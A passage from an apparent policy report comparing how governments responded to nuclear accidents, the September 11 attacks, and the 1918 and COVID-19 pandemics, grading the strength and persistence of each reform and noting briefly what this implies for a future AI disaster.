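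National responses to Fukushima were much stronger. Japan shut down all its reactors and in 2012 created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Germany decided to close all its reactors, although the accident had happened on the other side of the world. Fukushima had given new force to Germany's large anti-nuclear movement, which had campaigned for closure for decades.

Japan has partly reversed its response by reopening some of its reactors and, in 2022, abandoning its promise to phase out nuclear power. The new regulator remains, so those reactors restarted under stricter supervision than before. Germany carried out its decision and closed its last reactors in April 2023. Italy has not reopened its plants, but in 2025 its government approved a bill to allow new ones.

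### Grading the responses

The international responses rate lower on the response scale than the strongest national ones, mainly because no international body can force a government to comply.

| Response | Level | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and assistance conventions (1986) | International | 3 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | International | 3 |
| WANO (1989) | International | 2 |
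| Action plan after Fukushima (2011) | International | 2 |
| Changes to Chernobyl-type reactors | National | 3 |
| Italy's closures | National | 4 |
| Japan's new regulator and rules | National | 4 |
| Germany's closures | National | 4 |

The safety convention rates close to a 4 because its members check one another's compliance but cannot enforce it. The changes to Chernobyl-type reactors are harder to grade because the Soviet state owned, ran and regulated the plants. They rate a 3 because the state could order the changes but had no independent regulator to verify them. The closures in Italy and Germany rate a 4 because both governments used their power to stop plants from operating.

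All three treaties have lasted more than ten years. The notification convention had 136 parties by 2026, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It probably lasted partly because it demands little, so a government saves almost nothing by leaving. Closing reactors is far more expensive, and a government that later needs electricity has a strong reason to reverse the decision, as Japan's did.

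## How September 11 turned shelved proposals into law

Diplomats wrote the Chernobyl treaties quickly, in part because the IAEA had already issued guidelines on the same subjects. The United States had a much larger stock of unused proposals when nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US military. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died.

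Over the next three years, Congress passed laws on surveillance, airport security, homeland security and intelligence. Commissions and officials had suggested most of the provisions before the attacks. But some of what the government did had little to do with how the attacks happened.

### Lockerbie and the law of 1990

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. A senator recalled in the U.S. Senate's *Findings and Recommendations of the Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism* (1990) that the victims' families pressed for answers, but the administration at first resisted appointing a commission. The commission reported that US aviation security was "seriously flawed", according to Air & Space Magazine's *Special Report*.

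Congress passed the *Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990* that November. The act created new security posts and set a goal of having new explosives detectors in place by November 1993 (GAO 1994). Six months after that date, GAO's *Aviation Security* (1994) found that the FAA had made little progress and might need up to five more years to approve new devices, partly because promising detectors still had serious technical problems.

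Cost held up other measures. The commission had suggested fingerprint checks for airport workers. *FAA, Airlines Stalled Major Security Plans* (Pasternak, 2001) reports that in 1992 the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, hired William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, to testify against the checks. The FAA settled for background checks on job applicants with gaps in their employment histories. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the FAA also spent more than $2 million developing blast-resistant baggage containers but never required airlines to use them.

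The 1990 act rates a 3 on the response scale, because it was binding but the FAA let its main deadline pass.

### The World Trade Center bombing of 1993

On 26 February 1993, Islamist extremists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. Ramzi Yousef, who planted the bomb, later said he had hoped to kill 250,000, so the bombing was a near miss for a far larger disaster.

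The FBI identified the truck within days and arrested the man who had rented it when he went back for his $400 deposit. Prosecutors convicted him, Yousef and several others. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves*, part of the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, these successes gave the impression that the police and courts could cope with terrorism. Evidence seized from one plotter pointed to a training camp on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. But a trial has to establish guilt, and nobody used these trials to ask whether worse attacks were coming.

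Quickly establishing who or what caused a disaster usually helps reform, as it did after Chernobyl, but it may have slowed reform after September 11. Investigators correctly identified the people responsible, and the public then considered the matter settled.

### TWA 800 and the Gore Commission

The next push for reform came from an accident that people mistook for an attack. TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people. Investigators eventually blamed fumes in a fuel tank, but by then President Clinton had set up a commission, led by Vice President Al Gore, that spent much of its time on terrorism.

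The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security sent Clinton 20 security recommendations in September 1996, and Congress provided more than $400 million the next month. The commission's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) added 11 more recommendations. Five days after the September 11 attacks, the FAA told the White House that 25 of the 31 were "completed", but Pasternak found that few were in place and working as planned.

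| Proposal | Position by September 2001 | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Match every checked bag to a passenger on board | Spot checks on domestic flights | Airlines predicted delays and high costs |
| Fingerprint all workers with access to secure areas by mid-1999 | Checks on new staff at the largest airports | Airlines objected to the cost |
| Certify companies that screen passengers | Final rule ready but unpublished | Airline objections and slow rulemaking |
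| Install explosives detectors | Machines bought but often idle | False alarms and fear of delays |
| Use intelligence on suspected terrorists to screen passengers | 12 names on the FAA's no-fly list | Poor sharing between agencies |
| Assess security at all 450 commercial airports | FAA still studying methods | FAA rejected the recommended method |

Bag matching is meant to stop someone from checking in a bomb and then not boarding the flight. The commission first wanted to phase it in for everyone, but airlines persuaded it to begin with passengers chosen at random or by a computer profile. An FAA-funded study had found that matching would delay 14% of flights by an average of seven minutes and cost 25 to 52 cents per passenger, according to Public Citizen's *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public*.

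Airlines had said that matching bags to passengers on domestic flights would bring the aviation system to a standstill. After the attacks, they could choose between bag matching and other procedures until enough detectors were available. They chose bag matching, and flights kept running, the Transportation Department's inspector general told the 9/11 Commission (Mead (2003), in *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States*). Bag matching was easier because fewer people were flying at the time, but the airlines' forecast still looks badly exaggerated.

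Airlines hired private companies to screen passengers, usually choosing the lowest bidder. Screeners typically had 15 hours of training, and airport fast-food restaurants often paid higher starting wages. At some airports, annual screener turnover reached 400%. A 1996 law told the FAA to certify the screening companies. The agency published a preliminary proposal in 1997, withdrew it in 1998, and tried again in 2000. It was ready to issue the final rule in the week of 10 September 2001.

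Yeoman (2002), in *Airline Insecurity*, blames the airline industry for blocking or weakening almost every significant reform in the previous dozen years, with the FAA's cooperation. The airlines did have influence. They and their trade association spent $62.9 million on lobbying from 1997 to 2000, and the FAA had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. But the Postal Service also resisted checks on mail because it feared losing customers, and the FAA stopped requiring extra hand-luggage searches for passengers selected by the profiling system partly because of concern about discrimination.

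Nuclear utilities accepted intrusive inspections after Three Mile Island because one company's accident could hurt them all. A longtime FAA security official told the 9/11 Commission that airlines recognised this kind of self-interest in safety but not in security. The official described their approach to security rules as "decry, deny and delay". One likely reason is that attacks were rare. No terrorist had hijacked a US airliner since 1986, while delays and ticket prices mattered to airlines every day.

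The Gore Commission's proposals probably would not have stopped the September 11 attacks, even if fully adopted. Most of them dealt with bombs, and bag matching does not deter a bomber willing to board the plane. Airlines' checkpoint guidelines allowed knives with blades under four inches. Officials had rejected a full ban in 1993 because small blades were hard to detect and the extra false alarms would have lengthened queues. The FAA considered suicide hijackings as early as 1998 but thought them unlikely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*.

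Better use of intelligence was the most promising unused idea. The State Department had a list of about 60,000 known and suspected terrorists, and the FBI was already looking for two of the men who boarded the plane that hit the Pentagon, but nobody had told the airlines.

### The laws of 2001 to 2004

The USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 26 October 2001, made it easier for investigators to conduct surveillance and share intelligence. Clinton had asked Congress for wider wiretap powers in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. In 2001, Democrats who had doubts about the new powers kept some of those doubts to themselves because polls showed strong public support, according to the Hoover Institution's *The World That Didn't Change—Much*.

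The Aviation and Transportation Security Act became law on 19 November 2001. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to replace private screeners with federal employees. The TSA hired and trained more than 60,000 people and mostly met a second deadline, which was to screen all checked bags by the end of 2002.

Better screeners and wider use of explosives detectors were familiar ideas, but a federal takeover of screening went further than earlier reviews had recommended. The Gore Commission had left the FAA in charge and suggested studying a non-profit company funded by the airlines. In a report Congress requested in 1996, the FAA had advised against any change in how government and industry shared responsibility. Even after the attacks, the House passed a bill that would have let contractors do the screening under federal supervision, according to the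 Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*.

The aviation act also led to stronger cockpit doors, which airlines had to install by April 2003. Pilots had discussed such doors earlier in 2001, but the security chairman of their union had doubted that they would help. If a hijacker threatened a flight attendant, he said, he would open the door even if it were a vault. This was consistent with pilots' training, in which they were taught to cooperate and land the plane because hijackers were assumed to want to negotiate. A locked door became much more useful once pilots knew that giving up the cockpit could kill everyone on board and thousands on the ground.

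The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also followed an earlier proposal. In early 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had proposed a homeland security agency that would include border agencies and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Bush was reluctant to create a new department but gave in to political pressure and signed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002. The TSA and 21 other agencies moved into the new department in March 2003.

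Intelligence reform took the longest. The director of the CIA was also supposed to lead the other intelligence agencies but had little control over their staff or budgets. About 80% of intelligence spending went to agencies within the Defense Department. In 1996 the congressional intelligence committees tried to give the director more power, following the advice of a presidential commission. The Defense Department and its allies in Congress opposed the plan, and Clinton did not actively support it, so only small changes passed.

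This opposition persisted even after September 11. The 9/11 Commission published its report in July 2004, and victims' families campaigned for its recommendations. That December, Congress created a separate director of national intelligence with more authority over budgets, though the Defense Department kept its agencies.

### How much was new

Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, concluded that the attacks opened a policy window for change based largely on existing ideas, though Birkland found some innovation in cockpit security. Cobb and Primo, whom Warnement quotes, similarly found that the speed and scope of many changes in aviation security were unprecedented but that "none of the issues was new to the political agenda".

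The finding is convincing, though it sets a fairly low bar for calling an idea old, because in a large government someone has usually suggested almost any measure. The range of ideas that could become law changed in 2001. Federal screening went from an option that the FAA advised against to law in a matter of weeks.

September 11 is also a strong counterexample to the view that a disaster's size matters little. Airlines were able to weaken the reforms that followed Lockerbie and TWA 800, which each killed hundreds of people, but after September 11 they could not, at least for a while. The attacks differed in more than size, however, because they also struck the centres of American finance and military power on live television. The thesis *Policy change in aviation security, Canada and the United States, 1985-2005* (2007) considers the target, the attackers and their ingenuity alongside size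 when explaining why some attacks alarm the public more than others.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

Misguided laws also become easier to pass after a shock. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that this happened to FEMA, which helps states and cities prepare for disasters and recover from them. Emergency workers had responded fairly well in New York and at the Pentagon on September 11, despite communications failures. The attacks exposed weaknesses in intelligence and border control, but gave little reason to reorganise disaster management.

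FEMA moved into DHS, while the FBI and the CIA, which were far better placed to prevent an attack, stayed out. Birkland points out that FEMA was politically weaker and less able to resist the move. FEMA lost its preparedness work to another part of the department, and attention shifted from floods and storms to terrorism. Federal grants paid for equipment to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and politicians spread the money so widely that some small cities had plenty while New York and Washington ran short.

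Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, flooding most of New Orleans and killing more than a thousand people. Federal help arrived slowly. Officials were working from a national response plan that was only months old. Federal authorities had designed it from the top down, although local agencies do most of the work in a disaster.

Defenders of the government reply that Katrina would have overwhelmed any agency, including the FEMA of the 1990s. The mayor of New Orleans and his staff had also failed to carry out the city's emergency plan. FEMA's troubles had begun before the attacks, when the Bush administration ended a programme that helped communities reduce the damage from future disasters. Officials said they had little evidence that the programme worked, and Birkland accepts that few people had evaluated it.

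The reorganisation was probably one of several causes of the poor response, and nobody can show how many lives a separate FEMA would have saved. It was still poorly targeted, because it disrupted FEMA when the attacks had given no reason to doubt the agency's work. Congress partly reversed the reorganisation in 2006 by returning the preparedness work to FEMA.

### Surveillance and the war in Iraq

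The Patriot Act more plausibly addressed a weakness that contributed to the attacks. In 1995 the Justice Department had issued rules on when FBI intelligence agents could share information with criminal prosecutors. Agents wrongly came to believe that they could share almost nothing, even with colleagues on the same squad. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 all found that information was not being shared. The act removed much of the legal doubt. Clearer instructions might have achieved part of this without a new law, since the existing rules allowed more sharing than took place.

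Other powers in the act reached much further. The government used section 215 to justify collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, a programme the public learned about in 2013. A federal privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no threat to the United States where the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Supporters answered that the records could also rule out a domestic connection to a foreign plot, which helps investigators but is hard to count as a success.

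The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the most costly misdirected response. It too drew on an existing proposal. A 1998 law had made it US policy to support removing Saddam Hussein from power. Bush and Vice President Cheney linked him to al-Qaeda, but investigators found no evidence that Iraq had helped with the attacks.

The administration also argued that, after September 11, the country could not wait for a hostile state to give terrorists chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This argument could hold even if Iraq had no part in the attacks, but it depended on Iraq having such weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. About 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. The episode is one reason to fear that governments might use an AI disaster to justify developing AI faster.

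### Whether the measures reduced the risk

Airport security was weak before the attacks. In tests at eight major airports in late 1998 and early 1999, investigators working for Mead, the Transportation Department's inspector general, got into secure areas in 68% of attempts and boarded aircraft 117 times. In November 2001, Mead told senators that airlines were screening less than 10% of checked bags for bombs, according to Government Executive's *Alarming lapses in airport security still occur, Transportation IG says* (2001). By May 2003, he judged security "noticeably and demonstrably much tighter".

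No hijackers have seized a US passenger airliner since September 11. This is limited evidence that the new system works, because the old one had also gone 15 years without a terrorist hijacking. In covert tests that became public in 2015, federal screeners still missed mock weapons and explosives in 67 of 70 attempts.

The cheapest measures may have been the most effective. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, estimated in 2008 that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals. These estimates depend heavily on how many attacks would otherwise have occurred, which nobody knows, but the gap is so wide that the ranking is probably right. Passengers also became a safeguard at no cost to the government, since they now had reason to fight a hijacker instead of waiting for a negotiated landing.

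### What remains in 2026

The response scale suits safety rules better than it suits laws that reorganise agencies or give them new powers. Such laws rate a 3 here because they were binding but did not set rules for an outside body to enforce. The table has a separate grade for aim.

| Measure | Strength | Aim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act (2001) | 3 | Mixed | Mostly in force, but section 215 powers lapsed |
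| Federal airport screening (2001) | 4 | Good | In force, with some checks relaxed |
| Stronger cockpit doors (2001–2003) | 4 | Good | In force and since extended |
| Department of Homeland Security (2002) | 3 | Mixed | Still in place |
| Intelligence reform (2004) | 3 | Good | Still in place, with plans for a smaller staff |

All five passed the ten-year test for persistence. In 2003 Mead warned that vigilance could fade and that pressure to relax security would follow. The TSA has since relaxed some rules. It allowed small scissors back on board in 2005, and in July 2025 it stopped making most passengers take off their shoes, a check it had introduced after a man tried to blow up a plane with a bomb in his shoe. But in 2013 it dropped a plan to allow small pocketknives because flight attendants and others objected strongly. Cockpit rules have become stricter, and in 2023 the FAA required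 a second barrier outside the cockpit on newly built airliners.

Surveillance powers have shrunk more than airport security has. Congress set expiry dates for several of the Patriot Act's most disputed powers, so supporters had to win new votes to keep them. Congress renewed them repeatedly, but it ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and let the expanded powers under section 215 lapse in March 2020.

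## What the 1918 and 2020 pandemics changed and did not change

The 1918 influenza pandemic and COVID-19 each killed thousands of times as many people as the September 11 attacks, but governments changed much less afterwards. SARS and MERS, two far smaller outbreaks that came between the pandemics, led to stronger reforms in some of the places they hit.

### The influenza of 1918

The influenza spread around the world in three waves in 1918 and 1919, and most of its victims died in the last months of 1918. It infected perhaps a third of the world's 1.8 billion people. Estimates of the death toll range from about 17 million to 100 million. The most common figure, 50 million, would be nearly 3% of the world's population, compared with about 0.3% for COVID-19. In the United States, influenza killed about 675,000 people, nearly six times as many as the country lost in the First World War.

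Congress gave the US Public Health Service an extra $1 million in the autumn of 1918 but passed no lasting law on epidemics. Cities closed schools, banned gatherings and sometimes required masks, then dropped these rules when deaths fell.

Wartime censorship may have delayed action against the 1918 flu, but it probably does not fully explain the weak response. Censors could not hide the deaths from people who were burying their relatives. Newspapers in neutral Spain could report on the disease freely, which is partly why it became known as "Spanish" flu, but this did not lead to notably stronger laws there.

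Doctors in 1918 also did not know what caused influenza. Many blamed a bacterium that Richard Pfeiffer had found in influenza patients in 1892, and researchers did not isolate a human influenza virus until 1933. But governments have sometimes made useful reforms without understanding a disease. British towns improved their sewers after cholera epidemics when most doctors still blamed bad air, and the cleaner water reduced cholera. Nobody had an equivalent measure against influenza in 1918. The vaccines of the time targeted bacteria, and effective influenza vaccines arrived only in the 1940s.

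The epidemic also passed quickly. Philadelphia lost more than 12,000 people in about six weeks, and the war ended soon afterwards. In *America's Forgotten Pandemic* (1989), the historian Alfred Crosby stressed this speed, the distraction of the war and people's familiarity with deadly infections. In Downs's terms, the public lost interest before there was a solution whose cost people could debate.

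Finally, people usually had nobody to blame. Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's control, was an exception. In November 1918 officials let a ship with sick passengers dock there, and about a fifth of the population died. American Samoa, less than 100 miles away, kept the disease out and had no deaths. Anger at New Zealand's administration later contributed to a movement for independence. People can evidently turn an epidemic into a political cause when they know who let it in, although in this case they wanted self-rule more than a health law.

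The lack of a remedy is probably the strongest explanation, because it applied everywhere. Some governments did fix disorganised health administration, the one weakness they knew how to fix.

### New health departments and the League of Nations

The 1918 influenza pandemic contributed to public health reforms in several countries. In New Zealand, where about 9,000 people died, an official inquiry into the epidemic led to the Health Act of 1920, which reorganised the health department. South Africa lost roughly 300,000 people and passed a Public Health Act in 1919 that created a national health department. The historian Howard Phillips credits the epidemic with getting that law passed. Canada created a federal health department the same year. Reformers had wanted one for years, and the epidemic strengthened their case. These responses rate a 4 on the response scale.

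The influenza had less influence on the creation of some other health ministries. British officials had been planning a Ministry of Health since 1917 as part of post-war reconstruction, and historians generally think the epidemic played a small role in its creation in 1919. Soviet Russia established its health commissariat in July 1918, before the deadliest wave.

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, set up a health organisation in the early 1920s. Historians mostly trace it to typhus, which was spreading through Poland and Russia and threatened to move west with refugees. When governments revised the main treaty on infectious diseases in 1926, they added smallpox and typhus to the diseases countries had to report, but not influenza.

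The 1918 pandemic's influence on policy was in some ways strongest decades later. In 1976 a US soldier died of a swine influenza virus that reminded experts of 1918, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people within months. The feared pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare paralysis. In 2007 Howard Markel and colleagues compared 43 American cities and found fewer deaths in 1918 and 1919 in those that had closed schools and banned gatherings earlier and for longer. US planners used such research in guidance that year, and many governments took similar measures in 2020.

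### How SARS and MERS prepared Taiwan and South Korea

SARS, a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, emerged in southern China in November 2002. It infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 770. Taiwanese officials sealed a Taipei hospital in April 2003 with about 1,000 patients, staff and visitors inside, and the infection spread among them. Taiwan then strengthened its infectious disease law and in 2004 opened a command centre that could coordinate ministries and local governments in an epidemic.

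South Korea had a similar shock in 2015, when a traveller brought home MERS, another coronavirus disease. It spread through crowded hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals, which angered the public. Legislators later required it to publish this information and gave health officials more power to trace patients' movements, including through phone and card records. Another change let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency.

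Both countries used these powers in early 2020. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared, on 31 December 2019. In a 2020 article in the medical journal JAMA, Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook counted at least 124 measures that Taiwan had taken in about five weeks. South Korean officials asked companies in late January to develop tests and approved the first one about a week later.

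By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed 7 people in Taiwan (roughly 0.3 per million people), about 900 in South Korea (roughly 18 per million) and about 350,000 in the United States (roughly 1,050 per million).

The earlier outbreaks don't fully explain why some places had few COVID-19 deaths in 2020. New Zealand also had very few, though it had no serious SARS outbreak, and islands can close their borders more easily. In Canada, SARS killed 44 people, mostly around Toronto, and the government founded a national public health agency in 2004. Yet more than 15,000 Canadians died of COVID-19 in 2020. The agency's early-warning network had stopped sending alerts in 2019, after managers took tighter control of it.

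After SARS, China also built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. But in December 2019, local officials in Wuhan were slow to use it and reprimanded doctors who warned colleagues. A reporting system doesn't help much if the people who should report have reasons to keep quiet.

### The health regulations of 2005

SARS also ended a long delay in revising the International Health Regulations, which legally bind nearly every country. The old rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS. WHO's members had agreed in 1995 to revise the rules but had made slow progress. After SARS, they finished within two years, in May 2005.

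The new rules cover any event that could spread disease internationally. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an event might be an international emergency. WHO can also ask countries about outbreaks it learns of from news reports or other unofficial sources. Each country must build up its ability to detect and contain outbreaks.

The reporting rules helped somewhat in 2020. WHO staff noticed online reports of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 and used the regulations to ask China for details. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. But the regulations could not force China to share everything it knew, and many governments did little until March. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO called February 2020 a lost month. The regulations rate a 3 because they are binding but no body enforces them.

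### Why COVID-19 was an unusual warning

COVID-19 only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, though many commentators expected it to have the political effects of a sudden disaster. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, compared the pandemic with that definition. COVID-19 was rare and harmful, as the definition requires, but it developed over weeks, affected the whole world instead of one place or community, and became known to US officials at least a week before most of the public.

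COVID-19 still got enormous attention. Researchers counted mentions of new diseases in the record of congressional debates and in the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had a larger effect on newspaper coverage than SARS, Ebola or either of two new types of influenza. Congress also passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion.

These laws funded tests and treatment, supported businesses and workers, and loosened the rules of existing programmes. None was designed to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues argue that a long crisis creates several opportunities to change policy, but that legislators use them to provide relief. From March to June 2020, members of Congress mostly worked from home and voted only on COVID-19 bills. They had few chances for informal conversations in which they might learn from one another.

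DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform public health once the pandemic receded. They suggested that the changes could match those after September 11. In most respects this has not happened.

The lack of a sudden start can't be the main reason. Avian influenza was also a slow-moving threat, and the outbreak that began in 2003 never infected more than about 120 people in a year. Yet in November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion within eight months. Congress also changed the liability rules for harm caused by emergency vaccines, which made companies more willing to produce them. Legislators could concentrate on prevention because they did not yet have to pay for a pandemic response.

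### What happened to the preparedness money

Congress decides what the federal government spends. President Biden's administration asked it for new preparedness money several times, but Congress never approved any of the large multi-year funds.

| Date | Proposal | Preparedness money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | American Jobs Plan | $30 billion over 4 years | Not enacted |
| September 2021 | White House preparedness plan | $65 billion over 7–10 years | Not enacted |
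| September 2021 | Build Back Better bill | $15.8 billion | Cut to $3 billion, then the bill failed |
| March 2022 | Budget request for 2023 | $88.2 billion over 5 years | Not enacted |
| March 2023 | Budget request for 2024 | $20 billion over 5 years | Not enacted |

The first request was part of a $2.3 trillion infrastructure plan. When legislators began looking for cuts, Tom Frieden, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told The Hill that there would not be another moment like this in their lifetimes.

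In September 2021 the White House published a more ambitious $65 billion plan and compared it to the Apollo moon missions. Nearly 40% of the money would have gone to vaccines, according to Boston University's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal*. The administration wanted the first $15 billion included in the Build Back Better bill, a large package of social and climate spending.

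KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) shows that the House cut that bill by half, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, but cut its preparedness money by 81%. Broader public health funding fell by 55%, from $36 billion to $16.2 billion. The Senate never passed the bill.

In The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, Representative Ritchie Torres blamed the shortfall on preparedness having weaker organised support than issues such as climate change. Guarding Against Pandemics, one of the groups campaigning for preparedness funding, was founded by Gabe Bankman-Fried. Much of its money came from his brother Sam, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, a month before Congress passed its year-end spending bill. Earthquake engineers, by contrast, had campaigned through professional societies for decades.

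By early 2022, Congress was reluctant to fund even the response to a pandemic that was still under way. It dropped $15 billion for COVID-19 from a $1.5 trillion spending bill, according to The Week's *A lack of pandemic funding means 'playing with an infectious disease fire'*. A request for more than $22 billion also stalled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Seeks Funding for Future Pandemics as Covid Aid Stalls* (2022).

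That same month the administration made its largest request for preparedness, $88.2 billion. Of that, $81.7 billion was for the health department, according to the White House budget office (OMB, 2023). The department's share included $40 billion for vaccines, treatments and tests and $28 billion for the CDC (The Hill's *Biden proposes $81.7 billion in spending to prepare for future pandemics*).

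The PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on 29 December 2022, was the first broad reform of US preparedness since the COVID-19 pandemic began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act* (2023). It created a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy and strengthened the collection of health data, but it came with no major new preparedness funding, as Axios reported in *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). The annual spending package did include some increases for public health. Mello and colleagues argue in *The Public Health Fixes That Missed the Omnibus* that the package met several urgent needs but dealt only narrowly with what determines a country's preparedness.

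The act rates a 3 because it bound the government but set up no outside body to check compliance. Whether it will last is already in doubt. The new office opened in 2023, but in 2025 news outlets reported that President Trump's administration had left it with almost no staff. Parts of an older preparedness law, which Congress passed in 2006 during the alarm over avian influenza, expired in September 2023 because Congress did not renew them.

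### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

World leaders called for a pandemic treaty in 2021. As of December 2026, no country can sign the resulting Pandemic Agreement because its annex on sharing pathogens is unfinished.

The annex is supposed to set the terms of an exchange. A country that discovers a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, which companies need to make vaccines, treatments and tests. In return, companies that take part would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries care about this because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

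The main dispute is over how firmly to bind the companies. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the September 2026 talks wanted contracts. African countries have proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region that collected them. To get access, a company would have to accept that country's or region's terms and sign a contract with WHO to share the benefits.

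Critics of strict conditions point out that manufacturers may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share quickly only if they can see what they will get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia, for example, stopped sharing avian influenza samples in 2007 because it expected that it could not afford the resulting vaccines. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system for pandemic influenza in which companies sign contracts to share vaccines and other benefits. This system shows that such contracts can work, but countries may need years to agree on them, even for one type of virus.

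The talks were still going slowly in late 2026. In September, negotiators had not agreed on how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries' position. The European Union's negotiator warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement, according to Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*. National leaders at the United Nations called on negotiators that month to conclude the talks, and in November WHO said its members still aimed to finish by May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

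The Chernobyl treaties took five months and needed only three countries to bring them into force. They were much simpler because they did not cover who would get scarce goods in an emergency. The Pandemic Agreement currently rates a 2 because it binds nobody. It would rise to a 3 if it took effect.

### Amended regulations and the US departure from WHO

Governments had more success amending the existing health regulations. They considered more than 300 proposals and agreed on a much smaller set in June 2024. The amendments, which took effect in September 2025 for most countries, add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations.

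The amendments also create a committee of member countries to help carry out the regulations, but it can't punish violations. Its first meeting was due to begin on 31 August 2026, according to *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026). The amended regulations still rate a 3.

Eleven countries initially rejected the amendments. Seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval first, but the United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy seem to have had political objections. The US government said the changes would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions (HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025)), but WHO can only recommend such measures.

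The United States also moved to leave WHO itself. President Trump signed the withdrawal order in January 2025, and the government declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026. According to HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the country had been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. The main reasons the government gave for leaving were WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to reform.

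The 2020 pandemic led most governments to seek a stronger WHO, but it gave the US government a reason to leave. WHO does not accept the withdrawal as legally binding because the United States has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that WHO's members moved in May 2026 to suspend US voting rights by 2027. Whatever the withdrawal's legal status, the United States has stopped funding WHO, withdrawn its staff and stopped taking part in official meetings.

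### Voters reward relief more than prevention

The money is missing partly because politicians gain little from preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending.

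Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of about $195 million a year on preparedness and about $3.05 billion on relief, nearly 16 times as much.

The $15 estimate comes from data on natural disasters, so it does not apply directly to pandemics. The political problem could be worse for pandemics. They are rarer, so a president who pays for better preparation will probably leave office before anyone sees the benefit. Voters may also have sensible reasons for their behaviour, since they can see a relief cheque but can't easily tell whether a preparedness programme works.

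This obstacle mattered less after Three Mile Island because the NRC could make utilities pay for most of the safety measures. Pandemic preparedness depends heavily on public money, which its supporters must win again in each budget.

### The dispute over the origin

Scientists and governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan. Others suspect an accident at a laboratory there that studied coronaviruses. A WHO advisory group said in June 2025 that it could not rule out either possibility, partly because China had not shared the data the group had requested.

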